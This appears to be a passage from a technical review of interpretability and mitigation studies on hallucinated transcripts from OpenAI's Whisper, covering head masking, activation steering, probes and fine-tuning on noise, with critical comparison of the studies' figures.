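| Study | A clip counts as a hallucination if | The jackhammer clip | Reported rate |
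|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The transcript is not empty | Counts | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | *p* < 0.6 or *ℓ* > −1 | Counts, because −0.46 > −1 | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text remains after rejecting clips with *p* > 0.6 | Does not count, because 0.7 > 0.6 | 76.08% |

This text would pass Whisper's own test. If both tokens had a probability of 0.3, the average log probability would be −1.20, and only Wang and colleagues would count the clip.

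The rules may not explain the whole difference. For Whisper small on the same dataset, Aparin and colleagues report 67.09 percent and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 12.33 percent. Their word error rates for unmodified large-v3 on clean audiobook speech also differ, at 2.11 and 4.06 percent, so the two groups probably ran or scored the model differently.

Thresholds affect the measured rate as much as rules do. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala raised the no-speech threshold from 0.4 to 0.7, Whisper medium's average rate over three datasets rose from 13.08 to 42.75 percent, with no change to the model. Counting punctuation as output can have a similar effect. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced output for all 42 clips of room noise, but words for only 61.9 percent of them.

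The figure relevant to a user depends on the software that runs the model. OpenAI's program applies the two-part test, so Aparin and colleagues' rule comes closest to what its users see. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, which companies use to serve models, has no setting for either threshold. Its users would receive nearly all the text that Wang and colleagues counted.

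## Finding the parts of Whisper that produce hallucinations

Two studies altered parts of Whisper large-v3's decoder as it ran to see whether the invented text went away. Wang and colleagues traced invented text to a few self-attention heads, which read the text written so far. Glazer and colleagues found that changing cross-attention, which reads the audio, made a difference, but changing self-attention did not. Both results can be right because the two groups studied different failures and intervened in different ways.

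### Masking self-attention heads on city noise

A self-attention layer adds together the contributions of its 20 heads:

layer output = Σ *W*ₕ*z*ₕ,

where *z*ₕ is the output of head *h* and *W*ₕ converts it to the size of the residual stream. Masking a head deletes its term from the sum.

Wang and colleagues masked one head number at a time, from #0 to #19, and ran Whisper on UrbanSound8K, counting every non-empty transcript as a hallucination. Masking #1 lowered the rate most, by more than 30 percent. Masking #0, #3, #4, #6, #8, #11 or #19 also lowered it. Masking any of the other 12 raised it, which they took as a sign that those heads are robust to noise. But the unmasked model already produced text for all but about three of the 8,732 clips, so the rate could hardly rise.

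They then masked the strongest heads in combination and also measured the word error rate (WER) on the two LibriSpeech test sets:

| Masked heads | WER, "clean" | WER, "other" | Clips with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12% | 4.07% | 99.97% |
| #1, #11 | 3.80% | 6.07% | 70.03% |
| #6, #11 | 2.37% | 4.66% | 57.08% |
| #1, #6 | 5.70% | 5.48% | 50.16% |
| #0, #1, #6, #11 | 15.87% | 21.39% | 28.91% |
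| #1, #6, #11 | 3.57% | 5.98% | 24.10% |

The heads do not each account for a fixed share of the hallucinations, because the effect of masking one depends on which others are masked. In the table, masking #11 along with #1 gives a slightly higher rate than masking #1 alone, yet adding #11 to #1 and #6 lowers the rate by 26 points. Adding #0 then makes the result worse, although masking #0 by itself helps.

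Some of this is to be expected, because the decoder writes whichever token has the highest score. Suppose "so" scores 3 points higher than the end marker, and heads #6 and #11 each contribute 2 points to that lead. Masking one head still leaves "so" ahead, so the decoder stops only when both are masked. Wang and colleagues' claim that three heads account for over 75 percent of the hallucinations therefore applies to the three together, and the 75 percent can't be divided among them.

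The whole transcript was "so" for 55.2 percent of the clips. If masking the three heads had only stopped the decoder from writing "so", the decoder would still have produced text for about 45 percent of the clips. Masking brought the rate well below that, so it must have suppressed other text as well.

The same heads also help Whisper transcribe speech, since masking them raised the error rate on clean speech from 2.12 to 3.57 percent. Head #1 seems to matter most, because the error rate rose only to 2.37 percent when just #6 and #11 were masked. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the extra errors were wrong words and how many were missing words. If most were missing words, masking might simply make the decoder less likely to write anything. Training can also have that effect. When they trained the whole decoder on noise, it wrote text for 0.01 percent of the noise clips, but its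 error rate on speech was 100 percent, which is what a model that writes nothing would score.

### Three head numbers, 96 heads

Wang and colleagues describe #1, #6 and #11 as 3 of the decoder's 20 heads, but the decoder has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 640 in total. They later retrained the heads with these three numbers in every layer, which makes 96 heads, or 15 percent of the total. They do not say whether they also masked these heads in every layer. They probably did, because they used the masking results to decide which heads to retrain.

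Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, because each layer learns its own weights and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Masking head #1 in every layer therefore removes an effectively arbitrary set of 32 heads, and a single one of them could be responsible for the whole effect.

The experiment does include a useful control, though. Masking the heads for 12 of the 20 numbers produced no drop, so removing 32 heads does not by itself stop Whisper from writing. Masking the 96 heads one by one would show how many of them matter.

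### Cross-attention and repetition loops

Glazer and colleagues studied repetition loops using 102 Japanese and English recordings on which Whisper tended to repeat itself. The recordings came from Common Voice, a dataset of read speech. The researchers had seen loops when the audio was noisy or fragmentary, when a speaker switched languages, and when the speech itself was repetitive. In one case, a speaker said "hey" ten times and Whisper wrote it hundreds of times.

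In each of the 32 decoder layers, the researchers changed the output of cross-attention, self-attention and the feedforward network, either by setting it to zero or by patching in activations from a clean recording that did not cause a loop. Patching cross-attention stopped the loop in 76 percent of cases at layer 23 and in another 13 percent at layer 18. Changing self-attention or the feedforward networks had no measurable effect. Within layer 18, changing head 13 alone reduced repetition by 78.1 percent.

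Head 13 can account for 78.1 percent of the loops even though its whole layer adds only 13 percent, because the 13 percent counts only the loops that layer 23 had not already resolved. Suppose that, out of 100 loops, either intervention alone would stop 65, only the one in layer 23 would stop 11, only the one on head 13 would stop 13, and neither would stop the remaining 11. Layer 23 then resolves 76, head 13 resolves 78, and together they resolve 89, which matches the reported total. In that case, most loops would depend on both places, and disrupting either one would stop them.

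This calculation assumes that all the figures have the same denominator, which is doubtful because no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives 78.1 percent (79 is 77.5 percent and 80 is 78.4). The figure may come from a subset, or it may measure how much repetition remained instead of how many loops stopped. Glazer and colleagues also describe head 13 as one of 640 in the model, but 640 counts only the decoder's cross-attention heads. The model has 1,920 heads when self-attention and the encoder are included.

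This is better evidence of a specific mechanism than their experiment on "white lice", where any component that restored the spoken word counted as a success. Here, intervening on one fixed layer repaired the transcripts of most recordings, and the 64 self-attention and feedforward sublayers served as a comparison. But they chose the layers and the head using the same 102 recordings on which they measured the effect. They also do not report whether the repaired transcripts were correct or whether the intervention makes ordinary transcripts worse.

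The patch might also stop a loop without repairing its cause. A loop can run for hundreds of tokens, while the transcript of a clean recording ends much sooner. If the patched activations include those from the end of the clean transcript, they may carry a signal to stop. Zeroing the same cross-attention output would avoid this problem, but the paper does not give separate results for the two methods.

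In an appendix, Glazer and colleagues propose an explanation based on the size of the attention outputs in layers 17 to 19 during a loop. In layer 18, the cross-attention output started large and then declined, while the self-attention output stayed large. They suggest that the decoder first stops tracking its position in the audio, which triggers the loop, and that self-attention then keeps the loop going. On this account, changing self-attention fails because it comes too late. That is unconvincing if the researchers changed self-attention from the first token onwards, before any loop had begun. Self-attention in several layers may instead sustain the loop together, so changing one layer would not be enough.

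### Starting to write and failing to stop

Few of Whisper's transcripts for UrbanSound8K are long loops, since only 8.5 percent exceed five tokens. Wang and colleagues' measure depends mostly on whether the decoder starts producing text at all, while Glazer and colleagues' depends on whether it stops. Different heads could plausibly control starting and stopping.

A decoder can stop at the right point only if it tracks how much of the recording it has already transcribed, and it gets information about the recording through cross-attention. When it chooses the first word, self-attention can only use the start, language and task markers. Heads #1, #6 and #11 may therefore matter on noise because they pass on the instruction to transcribe. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by blocking only those heads' attention to the task marker.

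The interventions also differed in scale. Wang and colleagues apparently masked heads in all 32 layers at once, while Glazer and colleagues changed one layer at a time. An effect spread thinly over many self-attention layers would show up in the first experiment but not the second. The obvious next step would be to mask cross-attention heads when the input is noise, and to mask whole sets of self-attention heads during loops.

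Other recognizers provide some evidence that loops are a separate failure. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that with 30 percent of the audio masked, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words or tokens that nobody had said, 86 percent of which were repetition loops. For large-v3, the figures were 10,365 and 35 percent. Wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-generating decoder, also inserted text, but less than 2 percent of it was repetition and over half was phonetic garble. This suggests that loops depend on the decoder. Using a large language model as the decoder does not always prevent them. In Granite-Speech, which does this and compresses its audio heavily, loops made up about half of the insertions.

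Damage to an encoder can also lead to loops. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, studied two recognizers built on the Conformer, a type of speech encoder. One was a CTC model and the other a transducer, which combines each frame with the output of a small network that reads the text so far. The researchers skipped one encoder block at a time by replacing its output with its input:

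*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ₋₁.

The main measure was the share of transcripts that had no four-word sequence in common with what the speaker said. Skipping any block from 2 to 13 raised this share by at most 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in the CTC model and by 42 to 88 in the transducer, depending on the recording conditions.

An AI judge then classified a sample of the transcripts from the various interventions. When the last block was skipped, 87 percent of the CTC model's transcripts were garbled and 98 percent of the transducer's were repetition loops. None of the 354 transcripts in the sample was fluent, invented text. Sayed and colleagues conclude that a recognizer must stop following the audio before it can hallucinate, but that this alone does not produce a plausible sentence. A component whose removal ruins a transcript may therefore have little to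 do with naturally occurring hallucinations, and researchers have to read the altered transcripts to find out.

### Probes for transcription errors

Glazer and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect bad transcripts from the decoder's state at its final token. For each model they compared transcripts that had no errors with those that had the highest word error rates. These were the best results:

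| Model | LibriSpeech | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.2% | 83.6% |

All four figures come from layer 22. The researchers matched the good and bad transcripts for length, so the probes could not rely on it.

The paper's sample sizes are inconsistent. It describes 150 error-free transcripts and 200 bad ones, which add up to 350, but calls them a set of 400. The accuracies suggest a total of 300. Nearly all of Whisper's LibriSpeech test scores are multiples of 1/90 and the training scores are multiples of 1/210, as they would be if the researchers had split 300 transcripts 70/30 into training and test sets. If so, the best probe, on layer 22, classified 84 of 90 test transcripts correctly, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 86 to 97 percent. The probe on layer 10 classified only three fewer transcripts correctly,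 so layer 22 may have no special role.

A more serious problem is that the probes detect transcripts with high word error rates. Glazer and colleagues treat these as hallucinations, but misheard words raise the rate just as invented ones do. Bad transcripts may also come disproportionately from a few speakers who are hard to understand, so these probes, like the accent probe, could partly have learned to recognize individual voices.

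Sayed and colleagues' results show that a transcript can be badly wrong without being a hallucination. In unmodified runs of their two recognizers, their rule flagged 301 transcripts as diverging sharply from the speech, but the AI judge considered only 9 of these to be fluent inventions. Most were ordinary recognition errors in short utterances. Fluent inventions may be more common in Whisper, so this proportion can't be applied to it directly.

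In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested probes on human-labelled hallucinations in transcripts of real speech. Annotators marked 858 of 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts (23.8 percent) as containing invented text. The share is so high partly because they counted even a single invented word, such as "was".

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated transcript higher than a randomly chosen transcript without hallucinations. Guessing gives 50 percent. Linear probes on Whisper's decoder reached 81 to 82 percent. They did best in layers 14 to 16 and worse in the first and last few layers. Word error rate alone reached 80.6 percent, so it is a useful sign of hallucination, but it ranks the wrong transcript higher in almost one pair out of five.

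A more complex classifier that read the decoder's states over the whole transcript did better, with an AUC of 85.0 percent on the test data. It found two-thirds of the hallucinations, and 58 percent of the transcripts it flagged contained one. Its F1 score was 62.1 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for a classifier that used only Whisper's warning signs (the no-speech probability, the average log-probability and how much the text can be compressed, which indicates repetition). So the decoder's states contain information about hallucinations that these values don't contain, but much less than an accuracy of 93.4 percent would suggest.

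### Probes for non-speech

Glazer and colleagues used 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds for the probes that separated the two perfectly in layers 10 to 28. The speech came from LibriSpeech, Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech, and the other sounds came from MUSAN, FSD50K and AudioCaps, along with artificial white noise. No collection supplied both kinds, so the probes could also have separated them by differences in microphones, loudness, clip length or file compression.

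The probe could also have used the length of the finished transcripts, since stock phrases are shorter than audiobook sentences. Glazer and colleagues matched lengths for the error probes but do not report doing so here. A fairer test would take speech and other sounds from the same recordings and probe the decoder before it generates its first word.

Comparing noise clips with each other avoids many of these problems. Aparin and colleagues found that linear classifiers using only the encoder's activations could separate the noise clips that Whisper treated as speech from those it rejected. Some of the difference therefore exists before the decoder begins.

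### Why Whisper can detect noise and still write words

Whisper can hallucinate words on noise even if a probe of its decoder's state distinguishes noise from speech perfectly. The probe can use any direction in the residual stream, including one that may have little effect on the token scores. Suppose the state contains two numbers. The first is 5 for noise and −5 for speech, so a probe can read it without error. The second, which might reflect how common a word is, is 2. Suppose also that the score of "so" minus the score of the end marker equals −0.2 times the first number plus the second. For noise, this difference is −1 + 2 = 1, which is positive, and the decoder writes "so" instead of the end marker.

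Whisper's training may make this more likely. In training, the no-speech token replaces the language token for audio without speech, so a language token was probably almost always followed by text. During transcription, the software can insert the language and task tokens even when the no-speech probability is high. The decoder then has to continue from tokens it has rarely seen paired with silence. The software may discard the text afterwards, but a high no-speech probability does not itself stop the decoder from generating it.

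Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervened on this part of the process. They paired noise clips for which Whisper produced text with noise clips that it correctly left empty, and subtracted the decoder states of one from those of the other. They then found the directions along which these differences were largest and removed them while Whisper ran, using the same subtraction that Liu and colleagues used for speaker directions. Removing directions from early layers had little effect, but removing them from middle and late layers greatly reduced the number of noise clips for which Whisper produced text. For large-v3, they chose to remove four directions from layer 28, whose states have 1,280 dimensions. Removing more directions did not consistently help.

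They had computed the directions from ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, but removing them also worked on UrbanSound8K, where the share of clips for which Whisper produced text fell from 76.08 to 0.87 percent. The directions therefore probably do not just describe the sounds in one collection. However, they are not specific to noise, because removing them also made Whisper reject 10.5 percent of clean speech recordings as non-speech.

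The intervention raises the no-speech probability, and the researchers counted only text that remained after filtering by Whisper's no-speech threshold. Most of the empty examples they used to find the directions were probably empty because of the same filter, since large-v3 writes something for nearly every noise clip without it. The four directions may therefore control Whisper's estimate of whether anyone is speaking without changing its tendency to write "so". Counting non-empty transcripts with the filter turned off, as Wang and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

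## Suppressing hallucinations by editing activations and weights

Several groups have tried to stop Whisper from inventing text, either by changing its activations during inference or by retraining some of its weights. These attempts also test ideas about the cause, because an edit should work if it disables whatever produces the text. But an edit might also work by disrupting any of the many other computations that turn a noise clip into an invented sentence.

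### Three ways to edit an activation

Steering changes activations along a chosen direction while a model runs. The simplest kind uses a mean-difference vector. Researchers run Whisper on many noise clips and record the activation *h* at one layer. They average it separately over the clips that Whisper rejects as non-speech and the clips that it accepts as speech. They then add a multiple α of the difference to every frame:

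*v* = mean *h* (rejected clips) − mean *h* (accepted clips),

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Shifting selected features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more selective edit. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict from the feature activations *f* which noise clips Whisper will accept. The classifier gives each feature *j* a weight βⱼ, which is positive if the feature makes acceptance more likely. The researchers pick the *k* features with the largest absolute weights, shift each one the opposite way, and convert the result back into an activation:

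*f*ⱼ′ = *f*ⱼ − α sign(βⱼ), *h*′ = *Df*′ + *c*,

where *D* contains the features' directions and *c* is a constant vector.

Projection is the subtraction that Liu and colleagues used to remove speaker directions, here with an adjustable strength α. If *b*₁, …, *b*ᵣ have length one and are at right angles to each other, then

*h*′ = *h* − α Σ (*h*·*b*ᵢ)*b*ᵢ.

Setting α = 1 removes everything along these directions, and α = 0.5 removes half of it.

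Suppose activations consist of two numbers and average (6, 4) for accepted noise clips and (2, 1) for rejected ones. The mean-difference vector is *v* = (−4, −3), and *b* = (0.8, 0.6) is a unit vector along the same line. A noise clip with *h* = (7, 4) has a component of 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8 along *b*. Projection subtracts 8*b* = (6.4, 4.8), leaving (0.6, −0.8), whose component along *b* is 0. Adding *v* instead gives (3, 1), whose component is 3, close to the rejected clips' average of 2.2. The two edits can also affect speech differently. Projection leaves a speech frame with activation (3, −4) unchanged because its component along *b* is already 0, but adding *v* moves it to (−1, −7).

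### Steering Whisper's encoder

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues shifted 100 features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small. They counted a non-speech clip as a false speech detection if its no-speech probability was below 0.5. With a shift strength of α = 1, the average false detection rate over three noise collections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. With α = 3, the false detection rate fell to between 0 and 0.03, but the word error rate reached 98.4 percent.

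On the WHAM noise collection, the rate fell from 0.51 to 0.14, but about 40 percent of that drop came from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from steering.

Mean-difference vectors worked less well in the same study. A vector computed from the MUSAN noise collection lowered the average rate to 0.22, but one computed from WHAM raised the rate on all three collections, including from 0.51 to 0.57 on WHAM itself. Accepted and rejected clips can therefore differ along a direction that does not control whether Whisper accepts them.

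In a later study, Aparin and colleagues examined each encoder layer of Whisper small and large-v3 before steering them. They used linear classifiers to predict which noise clips Whisper would accept. The predictions were more accurate at deeper layers, and best in the last few. Averaged over the layers of large-v3, the AUC was 0.77 with ordinary activations and 0.80 with SAE features, where guessing gives 0.5. Using only 50 to 100 features gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them. But the classifiers did not always generalize. For Whisper small, one trained on MUSAN had an AUC of only 0.46 on WHAM.

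The researchers then steered the last encoder layer, this time multiplying each feature's shift by that feature's average activation. They counted a noise clip as a hallucination if it would pass Whisper's two-part test for speech. The table gives percentages, and its Chinese column shows character error rates on the FLEURS collection, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Model and edit | Hallucination rate | English word errors (clean) | Chinese character errors |
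|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unedited | 72.63 | 3.50 | 21.96 |
| Small, mean-difference vector | 65.55 | 3.53 | 32.25 |
| Small, 25 SAE features | 14.11 | 4.45 | 79.01 |
| Large-v3, unedited | 86.88 | 2.11 | 9.29 |
| Large-v3, mean-difference vector | 82.37 | 4.11 | 5.62 |
| Large-v3, 10 SAE features | 29.03 | 2.38 | 42.87 |
| Large-v3, 10 SAE features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33 | 3.70 | 59.92 |

Plain activation steering barely helped large-v3 and nearly doubled its English error rate. SAE steering was far more effective, but this doesn't show that the SAE features are closer to the cause, because the two edits differ in size as well as direction. With α = 5, the value for large-v3's last layer, a harmful feature at its average activation ends up at minus four times that activation. If the SAE's activations are never negative, as is usual, this edit both switches the feature off and adds the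 opposite of its direction, which may have effects of its own. The comparison lacks a control that shifts ten randomly chosen features by the same amount.

SAE steering greatly increased errors in Chinese, and tests on English alone would have shown almost none of this damage. For large-v3, steering two layers raised the character error rate from 9.29 to 59.92 percent on FLEURS and from 10.54 to 66.24 percent on AISHELL-1, another Chinese speech dataset. Aparin and colleagues point out that the SAE's training data included no Chinese. Even without steering, inserting the SAE raised large-v3's error rate on FLEURS to 19.09 percent, averaged over the layers. Poor reconstruction therefore explains part of the damage, and steering apparently adds much more.

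Steering can also lower the hallucination rate by ruining the encoder's output. When the researchers steered the first layer of Whisper small, the rate fell to 0.89 percent, but the word error rate on clean speech rose to 124 percent. (It can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors.)

Aparin and colleagues conclude that the encoder's representations already reflect hallucinations, so hallucinations are not only a decoder problem. The classifiers support the first part, but even an encoder that described every sound perfectly would represent some noises as more like speech than others, and writing words for them could still be the decoder's mistake. Steering may just make the noise look more like the noises that the decoder already rejects.

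### Removing directions from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used projection to remove four directions from layer 28 of the Whisper large-v3 decoder. They computed the directions from pairs of noise clips, where Whisper produced text for one clip and correctly left the other empty. The two clips in a pair could contain different sounds, so some of the directions may represent those sounds and have little to do with hallucination.

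Removing the directions on every recording made Whisper reject a lot of real speech, so the researchers also tried a gated version. This version first runs Whisper normally, then decodes again with the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. Figures in the table are percentages, and "clean" and "other" are the two LibriSpeech test sets.

| Measure | Unedited | Always on | Gated |
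|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clips with text, ESC-50 | 44.25 | 1.50 | 8.38 |
| Noise clips with text, UrbanSound8K | 76.08 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Noise clips with text, FSD50K | 21.35 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Speech recordings rejected, clean | 0.04 | 10.50 | 2.86 |
| Speech recordings rejected, other | 0.00 | 11.47 | 1.40 |
| Word error rate, clean | 4.06 | 12.95 | 6.17 |
| Word error rate, other | 5.87 | 13.13 | 6.57 |

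Rejected recordings could account for nearly all the additional word errors. When Whisper rejects a recording, every word in it counts as deleted. With the projection always on, Whisper rejected about 10.5 percent more of the clean recordings, and the word error rate rose by 8.9 points. The gated version rejected 2.8 percent more, and the word error rate rose by 2.1 points. If the rejected recordings were slightly shorter than average, the transcripts of the others may hardly have changed. We would expect this if the projection mainly affects Whisper's estimate of whether anyone is speaking. The measured no-speech probabilities are consistent with that explanation, since many noise clips moved above the rejection threshold of 0.6 while most clean speech stayed near zero.

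If the projection works by raising the no-speech probability, lowering the threshold might have much the same effect. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that a threshold of 0.5 reduced large-v3's average rate only from 47.23 to 45.99 percent, and they consider threshold tuning insufficient. But they did not test a lower threshold on the unedited large-v3. The gated version can only newly reject clips whose original no-speech probability was at least 0.05, so a threshold just below 0.05 would remove at least as much invented text. It might also reject more speech, so the important comparison is how much speech each method rejects.

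Their results for Whisper medium suggest the comparison would be worthwhile. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the unedited model's average rate from 29.49 to 13.08 percent, and Whisper rejected only 0.80 percent of speech recordings. Gated projection at the usual threshold cut the rate to 5.09 percent but rejected 7.03 percent of speech recordings.

WhisperX, which uses an external voice detector to remove non-speech regions before transcription, also performed well. It produced text for an average of 5.24 percent of noise clips, compared with 4.09 percent for gated projection on large-v3. It rejected no speech recordings and had a word error rate of 2.67 percent on the clean set. WhisperX may be the better choice for someone who only wants reliable transcripts, though it doesn't change how Whisper itself responds to noise.

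### Training selected heads on noise

Wang and colleagues retrained only three self-attention heads in each decoder layer of Whisper large-v3: #1, #6 and #11, which masking had singled out. They trained them on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. After three passes through the data, Whisper still wrote text for 69.79 percent of UrbanSound8K clips. After five passes, it did so for 15.51 percent, and the number of transcripts longer than five tokens had fallen from 742 to 91. The word error rate on clean speech rose only from 2.12 to 2.19 percent.

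Retraining therefore worked better than masking the same heads, which had left more invented text and done more damage to speech recognition.

Training the whole decoder on the same data raised the word error rate to 100 percent, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for training only the selected heads. The contrast shows that this restriction protects speech recognition, but it doesn't show that these particular heads cause the hallucinations. Training any small set of weights might protect recognition similarly. The researchers could test this by retraining three head numbers that had not reduced hallucinations when masked.

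The lack of speech in the training data probably also contributed to the collapse. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli trained all of large-v3's weights on mixtures that included speech, and the word error rate on clean speech stayed at about 3.5 percent. But those models still output words for at least 72.8 percent of real recordings without a voice.

### Teaching Whisper that the phrases can be real

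Zolkepli built a benchmark that measures both invented text and missed speech, because a model that never writes anything would score perfectly on noise. Its 11,852 clips include silence, music, other non-speech sounds, repeated speech and ordinary speech. In another 6,267 clips, a synthesized voice actually says phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". A further test covers ordinary speech in 58 languages.

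The Malay version of Whisper turbo, which had learned to write nothing for most noise clips, recovered only 41.1 percent of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0 percent for the original turbo. It also wrote nothing for 58.0 percent of the clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to avoid writing rather than to detect silence. It probably also missed phrases because the test covers 83 languages and the model had become very poor at most languages other than Malay.

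To remedy this, Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 on noise clips with empty transcripts and synthesized recordings of the phrases with correct transcripts. He tested 33 configurations, each with and without the 22,845 synthesized clips. Most configurations trained low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Adding the synthesized clips led the model to write words for fewer voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 configurations and to recover more spoken phrases in 32.

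The table compares the original model with the configuration that Zolkepli considers best. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Trained without phrases | Trained with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-free recordings with words | 99.9 | 15.0 | 47.8 |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8 | 51.1 | 82.7 |
| Word error rate, clean English | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mean character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5 | 68.0 | 39.8 |

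This pair is one of the two exceptions, in which training without the phrases suppressed more invented text but made the model much worse on real speech. Training with the phrases improved the model on both noise and spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for almost half of the recordings without voices and became worse across the 58 languages.

The benefit may not depend on the particular phrases. Adding them reduced the share of clips with empty transcripts from 77 to 47 percent, while the amount of training stayed the same. Zolkepli regards this balance of empty and non-empty transcripts as part of how the method works, but other synthesized sentences in the same voices and languages might have provided it just as well. The phrase test also used synthesized speech, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the synthetic voices.

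Zolkepli argues that Whisper's tendency to produce text for silence is "in the weights, not in the decoding loop". The decoding loop is the software that chooses tokens and applies thresholds. Without the thresholds, OpenAI's models produced some output for every non-speech clip in three sets, which supports the view that thresholds hide the text instead of preventing it. But decoding may still affect how much text Whisper invents, since Barański and colleagues found more hallucinations when the decoder kept more candidate transcripts. Zolkepli tested only greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and has planned but not run a comparison of 34 decoding settings.

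### Recognizers that learn from Whisper's transcripts

Developers often train new recognizers on pseudo-labels, which are transcripts written by an existing model. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper's transcripts, as did Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 through NVIDIA's Granary corpus. Zolkepli argues that this practice spreads hallucinations to new models because developers filter out transcripts that look invented. The new model then sees almost no examples in which the right answer is an empty transcript, so it cannot learn to produce one.

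This is a plausible reason such a model might fail on silence, but Zolkepli did not test any of these recognizers. And if the filter removes Whisper's mistakes, a model trained from scratch on the remaining data cannot copy them, so any text it hallucinates on noise would have another cause. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings. Canary's developers added non-speech audio to its training data to reduce hallucinations.

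Whisper large-v3 offers an indirect test of whether hallucinations are inherited through training data, because most of its training transcripts came from large-v2. In Zolkepli's benchmark, large-v2 produced words for 85.7 percent of silent clips and 98.8 percent of other non-speech sounds, while large-v3 did so for 61.9 and 89.9 percent. The rates fell, but large-v3 also had other training data, so it may still have inherited some hallucinations.

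### Why edits at different sites can all work

Editing the encoder's last layer, a late decoder layer or a set of self-attention heads can each lower the measured hallucination rate, so a lower rate doesn't prove that hallucinations begin in the edited component. Both encoder studies and the projection study used the no-speech probability to decide what counts as a hallucination, so a clip can drop out of the count while the decoder still generates text for it. Wang and colleagues and Zolkepli counted the text itself, which makes their retraining results better evidence about why the decoder generates it.

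However, those two studies point to different parts of the model. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced hallucinations by training only self-attention heads. In Zolkepli's experiments with the synthesized phrases, models with adapters only on attention layers still produced words for at least 76.2 percent of voice-free recordings. Adding adapters to the feedforward layers lowered that share in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 percentage points. Zolkepli concludes that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers". But when the training data lacked those phrases, the feedforward adapters helped in only 7 of 15 comparisons.

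Zolkepli also did not adapt the encoder and decoder separately. The smallest attention-only version had 7.9 million trainable parameters, which matches the count for adapters on all 96 attention layers, including the encoder's 32. The result therefore shows which kinds of weights are useful to retrain, but does not show where the original model goes wrong.

Whisper's hallucinations may not come from a single faulty component. If the model learned its stock phrases from captions that did not match the audio, training would have adjusted the encoder, attention heads and feedforward layers together to produce them. Changing any of these could then reduce the invented text, even though the mismatched captions originally caused it.

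## Tracing how audio-language models use what they hear

An audio-language model can use a recording to answer a question only if information moves from the audio tokens to the position where the model begins its answer. In a typical prompt, the audio tokens come before the question, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position. Information from the audio tokens might move to that position directly, or it might pass through the words of the question first.

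### Scoring an attribute at each layer

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tracked four attributes through Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and DeSTA2, which also takes a transcript of the speech as input. The attributes were the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. The study used 500 clips per attribute from the SAKURA benchmark. The prompts ended in an unfinished sentence, such as "The speaker's gender is", so that the next token should be the answer.

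At each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token and checked whether the correct label had a higher probability than the other labels. A layer's score is the share of clips for which it did:

*I*ₗ = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*y*ₙ = argmax *p*ₗ,ₙ(*y*)],

where *y*ₙ is the correct label for clip *n* and the maximum is over all labels *y* for that attribute. With five emotions, a layer without any information about emotion should score about 20 percent.

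The scores generally rose with depth, but with sharp drops and later recoveries. To explain this, Yang and colleagues separated the clips that a model classified correctly from those it got wrong. The score generally rose from layer to layer for the correct clips, but peaked partway through and then fell steeply for the wrong ones, so the overall curve is a mixture of the two. The end of each curve follows from the definitions, because a clip counts as correct only if the correct label leads at the last layer. The middle peak is more informative because it means that the correct label was ahead for many of the wrong clips before later layers favored another one, although a brief lead among a few labels can also occur by chance.

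The researchers then estimated the depth at which each model settles an attribute. Their "critical layer" is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds a threshold slightly above chance:

*s*ₗ = max(0, *I*ₗ − 1.2/|*Y*|), critical layer = Σ *l s*ₗ / Σ *s*ₗ,

where |*Y*| is the number of labels. If only layers 20 and 30 exceed the threshold, by 10 and 30 points, the critical layer is 27.5. The table gives the critical layer and the accuracy, averaged over three ways of phrasing the prompt.

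| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9, 85.0% | 26.2, 91.5% | 28.8, 33.5% | 27.5, 18.7% |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6, 67.5% | 28.0, 88.7% | 30.9, 43.2% | 29.0, 68.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4, 86.2% | 28.6, 90.5% | 29.9, 64.4% | 28.2, 88.8% |

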